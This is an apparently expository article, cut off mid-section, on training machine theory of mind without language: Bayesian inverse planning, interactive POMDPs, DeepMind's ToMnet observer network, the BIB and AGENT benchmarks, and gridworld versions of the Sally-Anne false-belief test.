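# Machine theory of mind trained in multi-agent environments before language models

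## What it means for a trained machine to model another agent

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Psychologists have studied it in children and apes since the 1970s. Between about 2016 and 2022, several groups of machine-learning researchers tried to train something like it into neural networks without using text. Some networks observed simulated agents moving around small artificial worlds. Others played games with other agents, including Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. Large language models have since learned to answer many questions about other minds, mostly through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text. This raises the questions of what the earlier networks learned from interaction that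 models do not learn from text pretraining, and whether the earlier work still matters.

An agent's behaviour can fit several combinations of belief and desire, and an observer, human or machine, has to choose among them to predict what the agent will do next. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. Presumably he wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he may have been nearly certain that it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway, or he may have come to drop a borrowed book in the night box.

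### The Sally-Anne test

A false belief is a belief that differs from the true state of the world. Psychologists value false beliefs as test material because a child who predicts Sally's actions from their own knowledge will be right when Sally's belief is true but wrong when it is false.

In the version of the false-belief test that Baron-Cohen and colleagues used in 1985, Sally puts a toy in her basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the toy to her own box, and Sally comes back. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the experimenter then asks where Sally will look, where the toy really is and where it was in the first place. The last two questions help rule out children who predict Sally's behaviour correctly by luck or have lost track of the story. Children begin to grasp false beliefs at three or four, but the ability does not become fully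 stable until five or six.

### The same problem on a grid

Machine versions of the test usually take place in a gridworld, a small simulated world of square cells where agents move and collect objects. For example, a gridworld might have a blue object in the west and a red one in the north. An agent can step in four directions or stay put. It receives a numerical reward of 10 for reaching the blue object and loses a little for every step. Its policy, here a neural network with some memory, is the rule that turns its observations so far into probabilities for its next action. In reinforcement learning, this policy starts out roughly random, and trial and error shifts it towards the actions that brought more reward.

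The agent sees only the cells near it, a condition called partial observability. Suppose it sees the blue object in the west and then goes behind a wall, and the experimenter moves the object to the east while the agent is there. When the agent comes out, it walks west. Nobody programmed a belief into it, but its policy still relies on what it saw before the object moved.

An observer that sees the whole grid and predicts the agent's path from where the object really is will wrongly predict that the agent goes east, making the same mistake as a child who fails the Sally-Anne test. An observer network, which learns to predict agents that it watches but does not interact with, has to learn from recorded paths that this agent's steps depend on what the agent has seen. If the next agent prefers red or sees farther, the observer has to adjust after a path or two. Meta-learning prepares the network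 to do this by training it on many related tasks, in this case many different agents, so that it can learn a new one from little data.

The grid can also hold two agents that earn their reward only if both reach the object. Training is called self-play when one learning process controls both agents.

### Inverse planning, the hand-built predecessor

The recent survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the earlier computer models of theory of mind into recursive, Bayesian and neural ones. The Bayesian line began with goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, wrote down how a rational agent would move towards any given goal and then ran that description backwards, from the movement to the goal. Their 2011 paper added beliefs. The core is Bayes' rule:

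$$P(\text{goal}, \text{belief} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{belief}) \times P(\text{goal}, \text{belief})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is how plausible each combination of goal and belief was before the agent moved. The factor before it comes from a planner, a program the researcher supplies to work out what an agent with that goal and belief would do.

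An observer can infer an agent's false belief from its actions, as in this example with invented numbers. The agent wants either the blue object or the red one, and it believes the blue object is either west or east. All four combinations are equally likely at the start. The planner gives a step west probability 0.9 if the agent wants blue and believes it is west, and 0.1 under each of the other three combinations. After one step west, the probability that the agent wants blue and believes it is west is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. After a second step west, it is 0.81/0.84, or about 0.96. The observer can see that the blue object is in the east, but this doesn't change the result, because the planner's probabilities depend on where the agent believes the object is.

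Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed the full version and compared it with people. A hungry student leaves his office on a gridworld campus with two parking spots, which may hold a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. He can see the Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had thought that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere in the scene. The model reaches the same conclusion. It breaks the planner's side of Bayes' rule into three steps: what the student can see from where he stands, how he updates his belief after seeing it, and how he then acts. For the last step it uses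 a softmax rule,

$$P(a \mid b) \propto e^{\beta Q(b,a)}$$

where $Q(b,a)$ is the value that the student can expect from action $a$ given his belief $b$. A large $\beta$ makes him pick the best action almost always; at zero he wanders at random. The researchers fitted $\beta$ to their participants' answers.

Across 73 scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's average ratings of the student's desires and at 0.78 with their average ratings of his beliefs. A simpler variant, in which the student always knows where the trucks are, correlated at 0.72 for desires but showed no correlation for beliefs (−0.02), so the full model's match with people's belief ratings depended on its representation of belief.

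The researchers had to put in a lot by hand to get those correlations. They specified the map, the line of sight, the cost of a step and the form that desires could take. Most importantly, they assumed that the student plans his route sensibly. The design originally produced 78 scenarios, but the 2017 analysis left out five in which the student took a needlessly long route, which made no sense under this assumption. The model also needed a lot of computation. In the 2011 version, Baker and colleagues allowed seven possible reward values for each of three trucks, which makes 343 combinations. The program had to approximate a solution to a separate planning problem for each combination, even though it was modeling only one student, on one small campus, who was not thinking about anyone else.

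### When the other agent is modelling you

The planning problem that the student faces is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a set of states, actions that change the state with known probabilities, observations that reveal it only in part, and rewards. An agent in a POMDP keeps a belief, a probability for each state, and revises it after every action and observation. Other agents can enter such a model only as noise in the environment. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe the obvious repair, the interactive POMDP, which dates from 2005. For an agent $i$ facing an agent $j$, they enlarge the state to

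$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

where $S$ holds the physical states and $M_j$ the possible models of $j$, including what $j$ believes and wants. If $j$ in turn models $i$, the beliefs nest. At level 0 an agent has beliefs about the physical world only and treats the other as noise. At level 1 it has beliefs about the world and about a level-0 opponent, at level 2 about a level-1 opponent, and so on up. In these terms the food-truck observer stands on the lowest rung that involves another mind: it models a student who models nobody.

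Their test case is a game with two doors, a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Each agent can open a door or listen for growls, which it hears correctly 85% of the time. Whenever an agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so the growls the other agent has heard no longer indicate where the tiger is. To judge how far it can rely on its own evidence, agent $i$ therefore has to estimate whether the other agent, $j$, has just opened a door (a creak gives a hint) or is about to, which depends on what $j$ has heard and what $j$ expects $i$ to do.

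The computation this requires grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If an agent considers $M$ candidate models at each level, then solving a problem nested $l$ levels deep amounts to solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, or about a thousand with ten models and three levels. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the game has a fixed end, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. For games without an end it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. With infinitely nested beliefs, the optimal answer can only be approximated. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) attributes the difficulty to a mutual dependence. To infer what the other agent believes, an agent has to simulate the other agent's planning, which itself includes an inference about the first agent.

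Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced computation by replacing full probability distributions with random samples at every level of nested belief, but the total number of samples still grew exponentially with the number of levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduced planning to polynomial time by assuming that the other agent acts as though it could see the whole state. An agent that sees the whole state has no false beliefs about it, so this assumption excludes the case the Sally-Anne test examines, in which another agent holds a false belief.

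### What learning was for, and three ways to do it

Researchers turned to learning to replace the hand-written planner and the computationally intensive search for each new agent. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presents an observer network, ToMnet, intended to learn from scratch both models of agents and how to do inference on them. In this approach, called amortised inference, the network does the heavy computation during training, over thousands of agents, and afterwards makes each prediction in a quick pass through its weights. The designer's assumptions move from the planner into the choice of training agents, which determines what the network predicts about an unfamiliar agent.

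The training setup also determines what a network is pushed to learn, and work from 2016 to 2022 used three kinds of setup. In the simplest, the network only observes. ToMnet received recorded episodes of an unlabelled agent and had to predict what that agent would do in a new grid. It saw the complete state and every action, but not the agent's rewards or policy. A wrong prediction only raised ToMnet's training error and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

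An agent that acts among others is in a different position, because its reward depends on what they do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, write the goal of such an agent $i$ as

$$\pi^{i*} = \arg\max_{\pi^i} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^i_t \;\middle|\; s_1, \pi^{-i}\right]$$

that is, the policy with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps from the starting state $s_1$, given the policies $\pi^{-i}$ of everyone else. Since the others' policies appear in the condition, it pays to anticipate them. It does not follow that the network will represent anybody's beliefs. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, point to chess and Go, two games that people had thought to demand a good deal of reasoning about the opponent, and that programs mastered through extensive self-play and search with no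 explicit theory of mind.

Another weakness of self-play appears when an agent must act with partners it never met in training. Two agents that learn together in the grid with the moved object might settle on a private convention, such as using two idle turns to mean "it has gone east". This would work well between them, but with a partner from another training run the two turns would be wasted. Researchers call the harder task of cooperating with an independently trained partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement, zero-shot coordination. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a game calls for adapting to the particular partner by taking the best response to one player, pairing it with another player drawn from the same pool, and counting the reward lost per step. In rock-paper-scissors against players who each always play the same move, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss,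 the average loss is 1 point per round. A game in which one fixed policy suits every partner would score zero, and an agent could master it without learning anything about its partners.

Text pretraining resembles watching more than either kind of acting. The model learns to predict the next words in descriptions of people who search in the wrong place, along with arguments, novels and transcripts of conversation. No partner responds to what it produces. Later stages of training can add feedback, but as Riemer and colleagues note, a deployed language model typically meets its users only after its weights are fixed, and has to adapt to them from the conversation. There are signs that this matters. On the hard tasks of the benchmark *EnactToM* (2026), none of seven frontier models coordinated reliably, though their accuracy on questions about others' beliefs averaged 45%.

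### Matching behaviour or having a model inside

Researchers do not agree on what would count as success. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, criticises the field for lacking a formal definition and proposes one. Much of the disagreement concerns a distinction that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, draw between matching what people conclude from someone's behaviour and matching the computation they use to reach that conclusion. They illustrate it with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers red. The robot would pass the test, but we would learn nothing about self-recognition from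 the result.

Riemer and colleagues judge theory of mind by behaviour. They define a capability by the problem it solves, and they see no practical difference between an agent that represents its partner's mind and one that responds equally well without doing so. They add that reinforcement learning methods with and without an explicit model can express the same behaviours. But they require an agent to act on its predictions as well as make them. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that correctly predicts "rock" a hundred times while choosing its own moves at random has what they call literal theory of mind but lacks functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. Van der Meulen and colleagues think the mechanism matters too. Someone who sees you hold a door open for a colleague cannot tell whether you worked out what she wanted or always hold doors.

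The argument from equal expressiveness seems weaker than it looks, because it concerns which behaviours a method could produce in principle, while the problem with trained networks is which behaviour they learn from a finite number of examples. A habit and an inference can give the same answer in every training case and different answers in the next one. Baker and colleagues found something similar in 2017. Alongside their Bayesian model, they tested a cruder model with no beliefs or plans, only fitted weights on cues such as whether the student was moving towards a truck. In the food-truck experiment, it predicted people's judgements of belief about as well as the full model did, 0.77 against 0.78. In a second experiment, people had to work out the locations of three food carts from the path of a student who alone could see them. The cue-based model, refitted with 48 weights, reached 0.61,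 while the Bayesian model reached 0.91.

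## Observer networks that learn to predict unfamiliar agents

ToMnet, the observer network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind, learns how agents generally behave by observing many of them during training, and it learns about a particular agent from a few recorded episodes. Its predictions are interesting only if they are accurate for agents that were not part of its training.

"Machine Theory of Mind" treats rewards, eyesight and policy as properties of the agent, while a grid has only a layout and rules of movement. Two agents in the same grid can therefore want different objects and see to different distances, and they keep these traits when they move to another grid. The task resembles imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. But ToMnet never has to act, and the agent may know less about the grid than ToMnet does, so ToMnet must also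 predict the agent's mistakes.

### From recorded episodes to a prediction

ToMnet consists of three neural networks. The character net reads the agent's past episodes, which took place in other grids. It receives each time step as a stack of 11-by-11 layers that mark the walls, each object, the agent's position and the action it took. A convolutional network processes each step, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, condenses the episode into a short vector of two or eight numbers. ToMnet then adds up the vectors from all the past episodes:

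$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the record of past episode $j$, and $f_\theta$ is the character net with its learned weights $\theta$. The sum depends on the number of episodes but not their order. Five episodes in which an agent heads for the pink object move the vector further from zero than one such episode. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes a system with the same three modules that takes an average instead, and an average alone does not encode the number of episodes.

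The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char}})$$

In the experiments that used it, its output had 32 numbers for each square of the grid, so it could hold information about particular places, such as where the agent had already been.

The prediction net combines both outputs with the current state of the grid, $x_t$. It produces a probability for each of the five possible actions, a probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends, and a map of where the agent is likely to spend its time from now on. This map is called a successor representation. ToMnet learns to match a map computed from the agent's actual path:

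$$M_\gamma(s) \propto \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbf{1}[\,s_{t+k}=s\,]$$

Here $k$ counts the steps from now until the episode ends at step $K$. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the agent stands on square $s$ and 0 otherwise, and the researchers scale the map to sum to one. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much weight later visits get. A visit five steps from now has a weight of 0.03 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 0.95 when it is 0.99. ToMnet predicts a separate map for each of three $\gamma$ values: 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

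The training signal comes from what the agent went on to do. For the next action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

which is small when ToMnet gave a high probability to the action that the agent took. The losses for objects and maps work in a similar way, and all three kinds have equal weight. The error passes back through all three networks at once. Nobody tells the character net that agents have favourite objects. It has to find out that recording a preference in the vector improves predictions in grids where the agent has not been before.

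Rabinowitz and colleagues call ToMnet's learned weights its general theory of mind, because they hold its predictions about any agent from the training population. The vectors it computes for one agent are its agent-specific theory of mind. In Bayesian terms, the weights correspond to a prior and the vectors to a posterior, which is the prior updated by observing the agent. Cuzzolin's 2026 formal account also moves from classes of agents to individuals, but its observer starts from a simulation of itself, whereas ToMnet has no policy of its own to start from.

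### What one observation is worth

The simplest experiment used agents that ignore the grid and choose among five actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers sampled each agent's probabilities from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent nearly always repeats a single action, while with $\alpha = 3$ it mixes all five. The researchers call all the agents that share a value of $\alpha$ a species.

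For these agents we can write down the best possible prediction. If an observer has seen $N$ actions, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, then the probability that the next one is also $a$ is

$$P(a \mid \text{observations}) = \frac{n_a + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ works as though the observer had already seen each of the five actions $\alpha$ times. With $\alpha = 3$, this amounts to fifteen imaginary observations, so one real observation changes the observer's prediction little. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it amounts to a twentieth of an observation, so the first real one almost completely determines the prediction.

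| What the observer has seen | Probability that the agent does it next, $\alpha = 0.01$ | The same, $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The action once | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| The action five times out of five | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet for each species, using 1,000 agents from that species. Each network was given zero to ten single moves by an agent, each from a different random grid, and predicted the agent's first move in a new grid. For this task, the researchers left out the mental state net and combined the moves with a recurrent network instead of a sum. ToMnet never received the formula or the value of $\alpha$, but its predictions closely followed the formula's curves. When the researchers limited the character vector to two numbers, agents' vectors pointed in different directions depending on their most frequent observed action.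 The formula uses similar information, since its only input about an agent is how many times it took each action.

The researchers did not find this surprising, and there is a general reason for it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give the argument for any network that learns to predict sequences from many sources. Suppose we draw an agent from the population at random and let it act. Let $\xi$ be the probability of each sequence of actions that could result, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the probability the network gives it. The network's average loss then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

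$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \pi_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\xi[-\log \xi] = D_{\text{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest only when the network predicts as $\xi$ does. An observer would make the same predictions by applying Bayes' rule with the training population as the prior. The network has to be large enough to represent this solution, and training has to find it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on prediction and gambling tasks and found that trained networks both behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the method as turning a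 hard sequential inference problem into a regression problem.

The same argument explains why ToMnet did worse on a species it had not seen in training. An ideal observer for $\alpha = 0.01$ that sees an agent move left once gives "left" a probability of 0.96 and each of the other actions less than 0.01. If the agent is instead from the $\alpha = 3$ species, it will move left again only a quarter of the time. The observer's average loss, by the formula above, is then about 3.50. An observer that gives all five actions equal probability has a loss of 1.61, so in this case a wrong prior is much worse than no knowledge. The opposite mistake is less serious. An observer that expects $\alpha = 3$ and meets an agent from the $\alpha = 0.01$ species has a loss of about 1.40, compared with 0.21 under the right prior.

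Trained on both species together, ToMnet learned to infer an agent's species as well as its habits. An agent's first move gives no evidence of its species, because every action is equally likely at first in both. In an equal mixture, two identical moves raise the probability that the agent is from the near-deterministic species from 0.5 to 0.79, and two different moves lower it to 0.05. After two moves to the left, the ideal observer weighs both possibilities and assigns a probability of 0.84 to a third.

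### Inferring goals and costs

For the next experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced random agents, which have no goals, with agents that plan. Each agent moved through 11-by-11 grids containing four objects and up to four random walls, and consuming any object ended the episode. An agent's rewards for the four objects came from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.01$, so one object usually carried nearly all of the reward. The agent lost 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for bumping into a wall. The agents could see the whole grid and used value iteration to compute their best route exactly.

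After observing one past episode, ToMnet could broadly predict an agent's next move, the object it would take and its path in a new grid. In a harder version, it observed only isolated moves, at most one from each past episode. Its predictions improved with more moves, but they beat chance even with none. It had learned, for example, that agents of this kind leave corners and that an agent will take the only object it can reach. In one grid, an agent that preferred the pink object started in a closed chamber that contained only the blue one. ToMnet predicted that it would go for the blue object, which is sensible because taking it ends the episode and stops the penalties for moving.

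ToMnet doesn't have to infer an agent's reward function to make these predictions, and its loss doesn't include rewards. Even so, when the researchers plotted the two-dimensional character vectors of 100 agents, those with the same favourite object clustered together. This happened even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action.

The researchers then gave 20% of the agents a movement cost of 0.5. Two extra steps now cost as much as the largest possible reward, so these agents generally took whatever was closest. An observer that watches an agent walk to a nearby green object has to decide between two explanations: the agent likes green, or it dislikes walking. We can estimate how an ideal observer would weigh them. An ordinary agent's favourite happens to be the closest of four objects about a quarter of the time, while an agent with the high cost takes the closest one nearly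 always. The probability of a high cost therefore rises from 0.2 to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5$$

A long walk to a distant object, in contrast, almost rules out the high movement penalty. ToMnet's predictions were consistent with this reasoning. After one episode in which an agent took a long path to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the orange object from any position in a new grid. After an episode in which the agent took the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object.

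### Agents that are themselves neural networks

These planning agents still followed a textbook algorithm. Rabinowitz and colleagues also wanted ToMnet to model agents whose behaviour nobody had programmed, so they trained neural-network agents by reinforcement learning. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a subgoal, marked by a star, and 1 point for then consuming its preferred object. Consuming any other object ended the episode without a reward.

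The agents belonged to three species. Blind agents perceived only their own last action and reward, but had a memory. Sighted agents without memory reacted only to what they currently saw in the 5-by-5 window around them. Sighted agents with memory saw the same window and also remembered what they had seen before. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others. For each agent, its input was four past episodes and the start of a fifth, cut off at a random moment.

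The 120 agents in each set came from only 30 networks, ten per species, so they were less varied than they might appear. The researchers obtained four agents from each network by swapping the input channels for the objects, so that a network that had learned to like blue would act as though it liked pink. They had also chosen the networks from the 20 best of 33 training runs for each species. A held-out agent was therefore a competent network from another run of the same training process.

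For these agents, ToMnet made good use of both the character net and the mental state net. The researchers measured the average loss on held-out agents with and without them:

| Modules in use | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental state net only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

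A loss of 1.12 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 0.33 to the action the agent took, and a loss of 0.73 means about 0.48. The character net accounts for most of the improvement in predicting objects, as expected if it records preferences. When the researchers gave the full ToMnet another agent's character vector, its loss on the next action rose to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing. The full ToMnet performed almost equally well on new episodes of its training agents (0.72) and on held-out agents (0.73), so it had not merely memorised the training agents.

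The observer network predicted different paths for each species without being told which one it was observing. It predicted that blind agents would continue until they hit a wall and then turn, that sighted agents without memory would take objects as they came across them, and that sighted agents with memory would explore the interior and look for the star. The researchers later used such agents in a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test.

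### How the wall-followers came to light

ToMnet learned poorly when its character vectors for the neural-network agents had two numbers each. It learned well with eight, but the researchers could see no structure in the vectors. They therefore penalized ToMnet for storing information, using a technique called the deep variational information bottleneck.

The character net now outputs a mean and a spread for each of the eight coordinates, and ToMnet draws the actual values at random from these bell curves. An extra term in the loss penalises every curve that differs from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1:

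$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bottleneck}} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(e_{\text{char}}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

For one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero when the coordinate is the same pure noise for all agents, and it grows as the coordinate becomes more informative. Training therefore favors using a coordinate only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. The researchers raised the penalty weight $\beta$ gradually from 0 to 0.01 and put a similar penalty on the mental state net.

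Four of the eight coordinates became pure noise. Two of the others separated the species, and two separated the preferred objects. For blind agents, whose behavior cannot show which object they prefer, the preference coordinates stayed at the standard normal distribution.

The sighted agents without memory formed two clusters, which the researchers had not expected. To find out what distinguished the clusters, they gave ToMnet the centre of each one and had it predict the move from every square in several grids. One cluster explored anticlockwise and the other clockwise, a difference that nobody had designed or labelled. An agent with no memory can get round a maze by always keeping the wall on its right or on its left, and each of these networks had learned one of the two rules.

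### The limits of "unfamiliar"

All of these test agents came from populations like those ToMnet had trained on. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that the details of the training setup implicitly define the Bayesian mixture that generates the data, and so the prior that the network learns. If a designer includes only agents that prefer one object, nothing in training teaches the network to expect an agent that wants two in turn. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this kind of novelty from a milder one. A network trained on coins with every possible bias can handle a coin whose exact bias it never saw, because that bias falls within the training range. But the theory does not guarantee good predictions for a source that calls for behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. They add that large language models train implicitly on a vast mixture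 of sources that nobody has written down, which makes it hard to say what would be new to them.

Two benchmarks from 2021 tested observers outside their training conditions. Both use a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at unexpected events. The observer watches an agent several times and then sees a plausible and an implausible continuation. It passes if its prediction error is larger for the implausible one, so random guessing would score 50%.

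Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, point out that Rabinowitz and colleagues drew their training and test episodes from the same distribution. BIB's training set instead presents the parts of a skill separately. In some episodes an agent travels to a single object, and in others it consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. At test, the agent must travel to one of two distant objects whose positions have just been swapped, and the observer should expect it to go to the object it has preferred so far, in its new position. Five-month-old infants already expect this of a reaching hand.

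Three networks inspired by ToMnet learned the training tasks but failed this test, scoring 26%, 48% and 48%. The lowest-scoring network had learned that agents prefer a particular place. The other two tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen eight times before. All three scored at least 99% on one version of a test of a more basic expectation, that agents take short routes, but two of them expected short routes even from agents that had consistently taken detours. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks may have handled the longer test episodes poorly, so the failures on preferences may not be due to a lack of understanding. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) proposed returning to explicit Bayesian models.

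Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made a more direct comparison, using 3D animations of agents that jump over walls, climb ramps and cross bridges. They extended ToMnet to handle these scenes and tested it against a Bayesian inverse planner with a physics simulator. When both models had trained on every type of trial, the extended ToMnet scored 90% and the planner 96%, compared with 91% for a single human observer. When they held out one type of trial at a time, ToMnet's average fell to 65% and the planner's only to 94%. When they held out a whole scenario, ToMnet averaged 71% and the planner 94%.

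The results for individual trial types show that the network had learned to predict choices from the obstacles instead. In some preference trials, the less attractive object lay behind the harder obstacle, so the obstacles alone were enough to predict the agent's choice. ToMnet scored 100% on these. It scored 57% and 67% on the types where the obstacles gave no such hint, even though it had trained on those types too. In another type of trial, the implausible video showed an agent passing through a wall. The network scored 100% after training on similar trials. Without that training it scored 5%, meaning it nearly always rated the path through the wall as less surprising than the path around it.

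The comparison favours the planner in some respects. Both systems received the exact positions of everything in the scene, but Shu and colleagues also gave the planner a physics engine and the idea that agents trade rewards against costs. ToMnet had to learn the physics and the trade-off from 1,920 training trials, whereas the original version trained on two million batches of 16 examples each. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training might have closed part of the gap. But that would mean adding agents and scenes until the training data covered the test, and the designer would still have to know which ones to include.

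Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin go further in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt ToMnet without the mental state net, trained it on more varied maps and found that it still predicted paths accurately. They attribute this to pattern recognition and doubt that meta-learning of this kind can lead to real inference about mental states. Their claim is hard to assess because they report no scores. The random-agent experiment also weakens their sharp distinction between pattern recognition and inference, because the pattern learned there closely approximated correct Bayesian inference. The results on the two benchmarks support the narrower criticism that a network can learn a shortcut when the training population does not penalise it, and that a test on the same population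 will not expose it.

### Observers as a way to understand artificial agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet partly because neural networks are hard to understand from their weights. People understand each other without knowing about each other's neurons, and the researchers hoped an observer could similarly make sense of a machine agent by watching it and summarising its behaviour in a few readable dimensions, without changing the agent. They also suggested using observers to discover structure in populations of natural or artificial agents, an approach they called machine anthropology.

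The wall-followers are the best evidence for this idea, because ToMnet found a distinction that was missing from the researchers' own description of the agents. Observers that learn from labels can't find such distinctions. For example, *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise intentions, such as picking up an onion, from a fixed list in the cooking game Overcooked. Its output is easier to read than a character vector, but it can't include an intention that the designers left off the list.

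The researchers acknowledged that they had worked only in gridworlds, with one agent at a time and an observer that saw everything. Working out what another agent knows that the observer does not is harder, and they left it for future work. They also had not placed ToMnet inside an agent that has to make decisions among others. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also criticises the observer's full view of the grid, and adds that the training objective determines what the observer attends to. Such an observer only answers the type of question it was trained on, while people often think about what others know or want without being asked.

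For interpretability, the dependence on the training population seems the most serious of these limits. A character vector holds whatever helped to predict behaviour in the training grids. If two agents behave identically there but differently elsewhere, the recorded episodes contain nothing that distinguishes them, and ToMnet will give them the same description. Predicting whether an agent will do something harmful in a new situation requires detecting this kind of difference. ToMnet could separate the clockwise agents from the anticlockwise ones because both presumably occurred among its training agents and the difference was visible in almost every maze.

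## False-belief tests in gridworlds and what passing them shows

An agent can hold a false belief about where an object is only if the object can move without the agent seeing it. Rabinowitz and colleagues built mazes for their neural-network agents in which this could happen. Each time an agent stepped on the star that marked its subgoal, the four other objects had a one-in-ten chance of instantly trading places. An agent with a 5-by-5 view could notice the swap only if it changed something within two squares of the agent. ToMnet saw the whole grid, so it saw every swap.

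The agents had trained in mazes with these rare swaps. An agent that saw the blue object on its way to the star, and has seen no sign of a swap since, should still expect the object to be in its old place with a probability of at least 0.9. Going back there is sensible, even in the few episodes when the object is gone. A swap that happened entirely outside an agent's view did not change its next move, which the researchers took as the sign of a false belief. Over the following steps, the agent tended to correct its course.

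### Swaps in and out of view

At this stage ToMnet could predict only behaviour, so nobody could ask it what an agent believed. Researchers who study infants and apes have the same difficulty, so they often measure where their subjects look when anticipating what someone will do. Rabinowitz and colleagues adopted this idea. They trained ToMnet on 40 sighted agents with memory and tested it on 40 others.

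In the hand-built version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent that prefers blue sees the blue object and then has to walk away from it to reach the star. The researchers forced the agent along this path and varied its length. After a short walk, the blue object's old place is still in view when the swap happens, and after a long walk it isn't. Without a swap, the best move from the star is left, back towards the blue object. The researchers measured how much a swap reduced the probability of that move:

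$$\Delta\pi_L = \frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap}) - \pi(\text{left} \mid \text{swap})}{\pi(\text{left} \mid \text{no swap})} \times 100\%$$

For example, if an agent goes left with probability 0.8 without a swap and 0.2 after one, the reduction is 75%. The real agents became much less likely to turn back when they could see the swap, and their behaviour did not change when they couldn't. ToMnet predicted both results, although its input showed the object moving in both cases.

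A network might do well on one hand-built scene by luck, so the researchers also tested it on swaps in randomly sampled mazes. They let agents play until they reached the star and kept the episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object on the way. They then compared what happened next with and without a swap, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of action probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

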